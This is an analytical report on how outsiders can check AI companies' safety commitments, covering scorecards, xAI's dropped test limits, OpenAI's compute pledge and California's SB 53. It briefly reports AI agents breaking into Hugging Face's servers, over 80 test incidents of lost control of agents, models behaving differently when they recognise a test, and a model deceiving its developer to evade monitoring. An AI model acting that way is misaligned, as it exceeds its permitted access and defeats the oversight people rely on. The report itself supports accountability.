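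Companies that expect to be judged by their broken promises have a reason to promise less, or to promise more vaguely. Suppose one company makes ten precise promises and keeps eight, while another makes no promises and does two of the same ten things. A list of broken promises would show two for the first company and none for the second, even though the first did four times as much.

xAI's documents show how numbers can disappear. In the February 2025 draft it gave example limits for a number of tests. It later reported Grok 4's results on six of them:

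| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's result | Limit in the finished framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% | None |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% | None |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | None |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | None |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% | None |
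| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 43% | 50% |

Of the limits in its draft, xAI kept only the one that Grok 4 met. This looks bad, but it may have an innocent explanation. The first five tests measure dangerous abilities, and xAI ran them with its safeguards off. A limit on a model's knowledge makes less sense if the company relies on filters and refusals to keep that knowledge out of the model's answers. The draft also didn't make clear whether those limits applied with the safeguards on. In the finished version, xAI added a different limit, which requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the questions are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

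The limit on lying didn't last either. xAI kept it in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written that December to comply with SB 53, under which breaking the limit could bring a fine. By April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was using a modified version of MASK, which made comparison with the limit uncertain. In the version of the framework that took effect on June 30, xAI (2026) dropped the number and wrote that it would proceed only if it determined the risks "to be acceptable", a rule that a model lying on 71.9% of questions would not necessarily break.

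Google's rule also became harder to check. Since April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has required a new assessment only if Google believes that a performance improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe, and outsiders can't observe what Google believes.

People who track promises can reduce the reward for vagueness by recording what companies do separately from what they promise. A company that never promised a safeguard and doesn't use it should look worse than one that promised it and was late. Trackers can also publish the number of promises too vague to test, so that readers see them alongside an otherwise clean record. Companies will still have some incentive to be vague, because a law like SB 53 penalizes them for breaking their written commitments.

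### A company can keep a weak promise

Grok 4 complied with xAI's 50% limit while lying on 43% of the MASK questions. AI Lab Watch argues that this limit would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing, which it mostly doesn't. MASK tests whether a model will lie to support a conclusion it has been told to support. That seems to have little to do with whether the model would pursue its own goals.

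A model with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well in tests, so a good score can't distinguish it from an honest model. xAI partly accepts this, warning in its framework that a model may change its behavior if it recognizes a test. Training a model to improve its score could also make the score less informative.

The same problem affects promises about misuse. In August 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests in its tests. About a week later, according to AI Lab Watch, the model still answered a direct request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it soon began refusing. xAI's report could still be accurate, because its test questions may have been easier to recognize as harmful. A company could therefore pass its own tests and still release a model that helps people make chemical weapons.

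Checking compliance therefore can't replace judging the standard, and people disagree about who should write it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's openness about the details is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best rules. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but thinks these cases show what happens when companies do. As long as companies write them, a verdict of "kept" should appear next to the wording of the promise, so that readers can see how little it may have required.

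## What do safety scorecards measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Checking a single promise takes a lot of reading, so many people rely on scorecards. A scorecard is an outside rating of several companies on a fixed list of indicators, such as whether each company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Two scorecards, Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, are worth examining closely because readers can check some of the work behind them using published material.

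### The White House commitments

In their August 2025 study, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording the companies had signed. For all 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. They didn't use press reports, leaks or outside analysis. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no sufficient evidence.

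OpenAI's top score of 83% means that the researchers found adequate public evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators, not that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises. Anthropic came next with 80%, then Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, whereas the others had signed at least fifteen months before.

All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only five got the point for publishing safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the one for sharing non-public information with the government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

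The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir gets zero on this commitment in the text but the full three points in the detailed table. Those three points also raise Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%. The next weakest areas were rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), red-teaming (35%) and work on society's greatest challenges (35%).

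The commitment to mark AI-generated images and audio had the highest average score, 92%. Many companies got full credit because they made no models that produce images or audio. This commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so those companies got 13 percentage points of their overall score without marking anything.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, so one of those discussions could have produced that lead.

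The companies' ranking also depends on how the scores are weighted. The main scores give each indicator equal weight, so a commitment with seven indicators counts more than one with two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the average score to 49% and moves Microsoft above Google.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But membership was itself the main way to get the point for sharing information about risks, and the members include several of the companies with the most money to spend on safety and on documenting it. The gap therefore doesn't show that joining the forum makes companies keep their promises.

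### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, gave each company a letter grade in each domain they were assigned to review.

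The six domains are:

- risk assessment, meaning how the company tests its current models;
- current harms, which combines results on safety benchmarks with privacy, real incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance, which covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers;
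- information sharing, which also covers the company's positions on regulation.

The table gives the published grades. The second-to-last column, which does not come from the institute, is the average of the six letter grades on the institute's scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3, and so on down to 0 for an F.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of the letters | Reported score and grade |
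|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66, C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28, C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01, C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32, D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88, D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87, D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65, F |
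| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47, F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33, F |

The reviewers' comments are often more informative than the letter grades. The reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much the model under review would help a person cause harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. On existential safety, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The panel also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

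The grades reflect the labs' practices as of early June 2026. The models under review included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. OpenAI tied for the highest grade in risk assessment, but the reviewers stopped collecting evidence weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grade doesn't account for that incident.

### Why the grades don't add up

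Anthropic's six letters come to

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

but the institute reports 2.66. The likely reason is rounding. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a number for each domain, then averages those six numbers. Readers see only a letter for each domain, and the letters appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28, for example, is much closer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0), yet the table gives it a C. (The results text in the same document calls it a C+.)

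If the domain letters are rounded down too, Anthropic's B- for safety frameworks could stand for anything from 2.70 to just under 3.00. Across all six domains, this would put its overall score anywhere from 2.55 to almost 2.90, a range that includes its reported 2.66. Rounding down could also explain the other eight companies' reported scores, which are all higher than the averages of their letters. Rounding to the nearest letter would not explain Meta's reported score of 1.32, because the highest possible average for its letters would then be about 1.26.

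A separate problem is that the institute doesn't fix how much each indicator counts within a domain, so reviewers who agree about all the evidence can still give different grades. The governance domain, for instance, has one indicator for company structure and three for whistleblowing. If a company deserves an A (4.0) for structure and an F (0) for each whistleblowing indicator, a reviewer who counts all four equally gives it 1.0, a D. A reviewer who gives structure half the weight gives it 2.0, a C.

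This discretion limits how finely anyone can rank the companies, though it doesn't explain the gap between 2.55 and 2.66, because reviewers use it before the domain scores exist. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from a C to a B, the company's overall score rises by 1 / (7 × 6), or about 0.024, which is more than twice the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. With fewer reviewers in a domain, each counts for more. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Large gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32, are much safer to rely on.

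### Comparing one edition with another

The institute marks whether each company's grade has risen or fallen since the previous edition, in December 2025. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. If the institute rounded the same way both times, a score of 2.30 would have earned a C+, so OpenAI's score may have dropped by as little as 0.02.

DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, a D in December (which should mean at least 1.00), and 0.47 in July 2026. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek became much safer and then much less safe within a year. Changes in the evidence, the indicators or the reviewers' judgment are more likely explanations.

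All of these can change between editions. The institute rated seven companies in July 2025, eight that December and nine in July 2026. In the latest edition it added a reviewer and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. Both indicators are in the current harms domain, so a company's grade there could fall because of something it had been doing all along. New incidents also affect grades in this domain. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that current harms scores had already dropped considerably by December 2025, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT. Readers can't tell from the letter grades alone how much of a change came from new incidents and how much from new indicators.

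A company's score can also stay steady while its policies change. Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later, although in between it gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The reviewers objected strongly to that, so either it counted for little in the total or improvements elsewhere offset it. Comparing the evidence for one indicator in both editions is a better way to find out how a company has changed.

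### Other scorecards, and which are still maintained

The Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project, 2025) graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments just after their February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, had not publicly done everything they promised. Meta had published a framework, so the tracker checks more than whether a document exists.

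Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also had a scorecard, focused on preventing catastrophe. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft 67% for the security of their model weights, because each had published evidence for two of the three indicators. Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing to protect their weights from the most capable state attackers, and gave no company more than 5%. The two results could both be right, because a percentage depends heavily on the standard used. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great" about his numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

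SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks section of its scorecard, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. So if two of these scorecards give a company similar ratings, both ratings may be based on the same evidence.

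A similar study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria each. It gives quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can see why the researchers gave it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, uses 100 indicators to score how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and newly added companies such as xAI. IBM came first with 95, though it scored only 53% in the White House study. A company can be very open about how it builds its models and still publish little about its specific commitments to the White House.

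| Scorecard | What it rates | Latest results | Still maintained in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 commitments | Evidence to December 2024 | No, a one-time study |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices in general | July 2026 | Yes, about twice a year |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Follow-through on the Seoul promises | Grades from February 2025 | Unclear |
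| AI Lab Watch | Preparation for catastrophic risks | September 2025 | No; Stein-Perlman stopped that month |
| SaferAI ratings | Published safety frameworks | July 2026 | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | December 2025 | Probably; editions are irregular |

Old grades can circulate for a long time. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), mentions the Seoul tracker. Anyone who takes a grade from a report like that should check the original for its date.

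### Does a low grade mean bad conduct?

A low score sometimes means only that the company disclosed nothing. The White House study deliberately gives a zero in such cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The low average score for security may therefore be partly due to reasonable secrecy.

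The Future of Life Institute dealt with the same problem by leaving the protection of weights out of its index, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare. This is fairer to a company that keeps its defenses secret, but a company with terrible security isn't marked down for it. Readers can't use either scorecard to find out which company's weights are safest.

The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all failed the governance domain, where some reviewers found "not much to evaluate". Other reviewers noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. This is weak evidence of good practice, since a company without a reporting channel would be less likely to produce a public case. Still, an F for lack of evidence is different from xAI's F for current harms, where the reviewers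 cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of children.

Good grades can overstate how well a company behaves, because it is easier to give credit for a document than for behavior. In the White House study, the researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, though they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere.

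The AI Safety Index includes more evidence about conduct, such as lawsuits and benchmark results. But it gives information sharing the same weight as existential safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score highest on information sharing. Without that domain, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.40. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies include publishing a whistleblower policy. Employees and outsiders can hold a company to a published policy, but publication doesn't show that a manager would listen to someone who used it.

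The institute also warns that benchmark results are "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" of harm, and that it may undervalue what is hard to measure, such as safety culture.

### What the companies say about themselves

The Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey in April 2026 to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that does not answer can lose credit both for that and because the reviewers have less evidence about it. This may have contributed to xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, since it had answered the survey for earlier editions.

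The institute can't check the answers. For example, it lists Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own response. The institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation.

The survey is more useful when a company admits something unflattering. OpenAI said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company explained how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by being more open than its competitors. If reviewers penalize such answers more than silence, companies will learn to leave the question blank.

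### Do the reviewers share a viewpoint?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panelists are also seriously worried about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people without financial ties can still share an outlook. The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

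One indicator records whether companies have endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement is one of the institute's own projects, so the indicator comes close to measuring whether companies agree with the institute. A company that considers such a ban unwise could take great care with its models and still get no credit on this indicator. It is unclear how much this affects a company's score, because the indicator is one of ten in its domain and reviewers can give it whatever weight they like.

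The reviewers' shared outlook probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Their worries should matter most in the existential safety domain, but removing that domain and averaging the other five grades leaves every company in the same place as averaging all six. A more optimistic panel might have given Anthropic a B instead of a C+, but it would have had to read the evidence very differently to rank Mistral above Anthropic. Optimists might disagree more with the reviewers about particular decisions. For example, someone persuaded by Holden Karnofsky's defense of Anthropic's new policy would not mark the company down for abandoning a promise it was unlikely to keep.

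Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models. Businesses can adapt Mistral's models and add the safety controls they need, so testing a model without those controls may make it look worse than it is in practice. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself, and that open models are a check on that risk because outsiders can examine them.

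The objection is partly valid. One indicator asks whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard to do once anybody can download the weights. None of the 37 indicators covers the concentration of power that worries Mistral. But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades. Alibaba and Z.ai have also released model weights, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. A company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblower policy, or the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

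## Can outsiders check how much of a lab's research is about safety?

A lab can earn credit on scorecards for the safety research it publishes, but scorecards can't show how much of its staff, money and computing power that research gets. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly time on specialized chips) to the problem over four years.

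Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, citing six unnamed people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, which Sutskever had supported, while another said it had existed from the start.

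OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The team was very probably short of compute, since six insiders and one of its leaders gave similar accounts. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said many teams would contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. It also never explained the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team didn't know whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The four years end in July 2027, so under the last interpretation most of the compute isn't due yet.

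The promise also changed as people repeated it. In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honor the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Altman restated it in an August 1 post, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024).

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | Senators' letter, 2024 | Altman, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of what? | Compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's computing resources | "The computing resources" |
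| For what? | Aligning superintelligence | Research on AI safety | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |
| Over what period? | Four years | Not stated | Not stated |

Altman's version is a different promise, although he introduced it with "as we said last july". Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year, reaching 800 by July 2026. Twenty percent of the 2023 capacity would be 20 units, or 2.5% of the 2026 total, while 20% of the 2026 capacity would be 160 units. Altman's version therefore sounds much more generous, but it is also easier to satisfy, because "safety efforts" could include routine work such as stopping people from misusing ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to this routine work.

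To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts toward the 20%, and how much those projects have used. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of this, though its quarterly budgets presumably contain much of it. It is fairest to record that the team didn't get the compute it expected, and that outsiders can't determine whether the company is keeping the pledge.

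### Counting papers

Published papers are the easiest evidence to collect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The review included papers that were on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, and that could help make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Thirty-one were about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developers.

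This is useful for finding neglected topics, but it can't give a safety share because Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, or 12.5%. For the companies alone it was 383 of 2,540 papers, or 15%, against 12% for the universities. (Their table gives 2,157 papers for the companies under "All Generative AI", but the totals only add up if this row excludes the safety papers.)

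The figure of 1,178 depends heavily on how safety research is defined. The researchers first selected every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "alignment" and "bias", but also "control", "testing", "evaluation" and "benchmarking", so a paper that only benchmarks a translation model would pass this step. They then had a language model check whether each paper was about reducing or identifying harms, or making models safer and more reliable.

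Strauss and colleagues write that the keywords roughly halved the collection and that the second step removed around two-thirds of what was left. These figures are approximate, since a half followed by two-thirds would leave about 1,570 papers. Working backward from 1,178 instead, the keywords would have selected about 3,530. So the same 9,439 papers give two very different answers:

| Definition of a safety paper | Papers | Share |
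|---|---|---|
| Contains one of the keywords | About 3,530 to 4,720 | 37–50% |
| Contains a keyword, and the language model agrees that it concerns safety or reliability | 1,178 | 12.5% |

Over a third of these papers "address safety, testing or evaluation", while an eighth are about safety, so a company could truthfully cite the higher figure and a critic the lower one. Even the narrower definition includes privacy, bias and policy, most of which Delaney and colleagues left out.

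The 15% figure for companies also mostly reflects Google's papers. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit for its share of a paper's authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. By this method, Google DeepMind had 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62. The count leaves out system cards, where the companies report many of their safety tests, and it missed the final version of OpenAI's best-known paper on learning from human feedback. That paper has about 13,000 citations, whereas Strauss and colleagues credited all of OpenAI's research with 17,709. Rankings of the labs by citations are therefore even less reliable than rankings by number of papers.

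More recent counts cover the whole field. *Brainrot* (2026) classifies about 12% of papers at the leading machine learning and language conferences in 2025 as safety research, up from 9% in 2022. A narrower definition, which treats fairness, truthfulness and reliability as separate subjects, gives 6.1% for the three main machine learning conferences in 2025 and 8.3% for the two that had accepted papers by mid-2026. Safety research is growing, but university researchers write many of these papers, so the figures are weak evidence of any lab's priorities.

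### Why publications can't represent the work

Labs publish only part of their research, and they withhold some kinds more than others. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite a press report that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. If a lab stops publishing work that would help its rivals, the safety share of its publications rises even if its research stays the same. Suppose a lab finishes 10 safety projects and 90 others each year. In the first year it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 72 of the others, so safety makes up 10% of its 80 papers. The next year it again publishes 8 safety projects but only 12 of the others, and the share rises to 40%.

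Counting published papers can also understate how much safety research a lab does. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private. A paper on how a model's safeguards work may help people get around them, and results that make models more useful as well as safer may help competitors or foreign governments. Some researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. So the absence of papers on controlling untrustworthy models didn't prove that nobody was working on it.

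Even if the labs published everything, outsiders would still have to decide how to count research that serves both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, and therefore easier to sell. Someone who considers this kind of work product development could remove all 31 human-feedback papers from the list of 80, leaving 49. Someone else could reasonably keep them all. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

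### Staff, departures and job advertisements

Staff numbers at least include people who don't publish. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 was roughly 3% of the company. But other employees also worked on safety, and a safety team's share of compute can be far larger or smaller than its share of staff.

Team names don't reliably show whether safety research continues after a reorganization. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold Superalignment into its broader research. Holmes recounts in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it was doing this instead of keeping the researchers cloistered. The count of people on safety teams would have fallen by 25 whether they kept doing the same work or their new managers gave them other work, so outsiders could not tell from the count or the announcement whether safety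 research had been lost. Anthropic's November 2026 statement that it was moving more than 100 people to safety and security is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many already worked there and what the newcomers will do.

Departures are better evidence of disagreement than of how a company divides its resources. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Some of those who left gave reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. But the estimate leaves out new hires and depends on who is classed as safety staff. Departures can also strengthen safety research elsewhere, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic.

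The timing of a departure can be misleading too. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his exit days before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. The timing is worth recording, but it alone doesn't show why he left or whether his leaving made any difference.

Job advertisements show what a company says it wants to do next. When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it invited applications from research engineers, scientists and managers. Those advertisements would have suggested a growing commitment to safety, but the team no longer existed ten months later. One advertisement can also fill several positions or none, and companies can move existing staff without advertising. Saved copies still show what duties a company attached to a "safety" job, which can range from studying deceptive models to handling complaints about abuse.

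### Spending and the companies' own figures

Securities filings have audited totals, but accounting rules don't require a company to divide its research spending by purpose. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses Anthropic's S-1 to calculate that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 62% and 73%, respectively, therefore went to everything else, including research, model development, internal use and free users. Safety research is part of that remainder, but the bound can't show how large a part.

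Anthropic has given a more direct figure. According to Gan, safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute during one week of 2026. If research used between half and three-quarters of all its compute, which is only a guess, safety's share of the total was between 3% and 4.5%. This is one of the few numbers any lab has offered, and it is somewhat more believable because it isn't especially flattering. But it covers a single week, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic classified its projects. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of a fixed stock of compute, not of the compute used for research.

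Other company statements are easier to verify but less informative. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute could confirm that the money arrived, but the grant is tiny compared with the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, and it doesn't show how much alignment research the company does itself. More general assurances deserve less weight. The Future of Life Institute compared what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and judged their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

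### What a checkable figure would look like

The most useful disclosure would be an audited figure for the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research. Computing power is easier to measure than effort because there are records of which chips ran and for how long. Gan explains that cloud providers can already tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so an auditor would need project descriptions as well as usage logs.

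A company could sort its research projects into those mainly about safety, those mainly about capability, and those that serve both purposes. If these categories used 4%, 87% and 9% of research compute, the company would report a safety share of 4% under a narrow definition and 13% under a broad one that includes the dual-purpose projects. An auditor would take a sample of projects, check the logs, and see whether an independent reviewer would have sorted them the same way. The company would also have to publish its definitions, say whether the share is of research compute or all compute, and cover a full year so that it couldn't choose a week when the share was unusually high. If it changed a definition, it would recalculate the earlier figures.

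Even an accurate share of compute would be an incomplete measure of effort, because some safety research needs a lot of thought but little compute. Gan's model assumes that half of a lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The assumptions haven't been measured, but they are a good reason to publish staff time alongside compute.

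Companies have reasons to keep these figures private. Competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown how much a lab is investing in its next model. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between uses, so a quarterly figure might change for reasons unrelated to its priorities. A listed company could also face lawsuits if it published an incorrect figure. Once people judge labs by the share of their research that is about safety, managers have an incentive to relabel ordinary testing as safety research.

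The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a company could publish percentages for the past year and show the amounts only to the auditor. Relabeling is the more serious problem. Because of it, the auditor would have to examine individual projects, and a narrow figure is worth having even though it omits some real safety work.

OpenAI could start with the yearly report it owes the public on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include specific numbers for the staff, funding and technology it gives its safety committee, so that outsiders can follow them over time. OpenAI could also report how much compute it has counted toward its 2023 pledge so far, while it still has time to make up any shortfall before July 2027.

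## What can regulators, auditors and employees confirm that the public cannot?

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had told his office about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents to the public. Officials, auditors and employees can see records that the public can't, but laws, contracts and the companies themselves limit what they can share.

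### What companies have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

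Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of how they assessed the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The public can't obtain any of these reports under state records law. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

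SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most qualifying incidents must involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and did $5 million of damage but hurt nobody might not count. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report most of its 80 incidents.

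California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but nobody has to check whether a company follows its framework. Earlier California proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, but the final law doesn't. A large developer only has to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so one that used none could comply by saying so.

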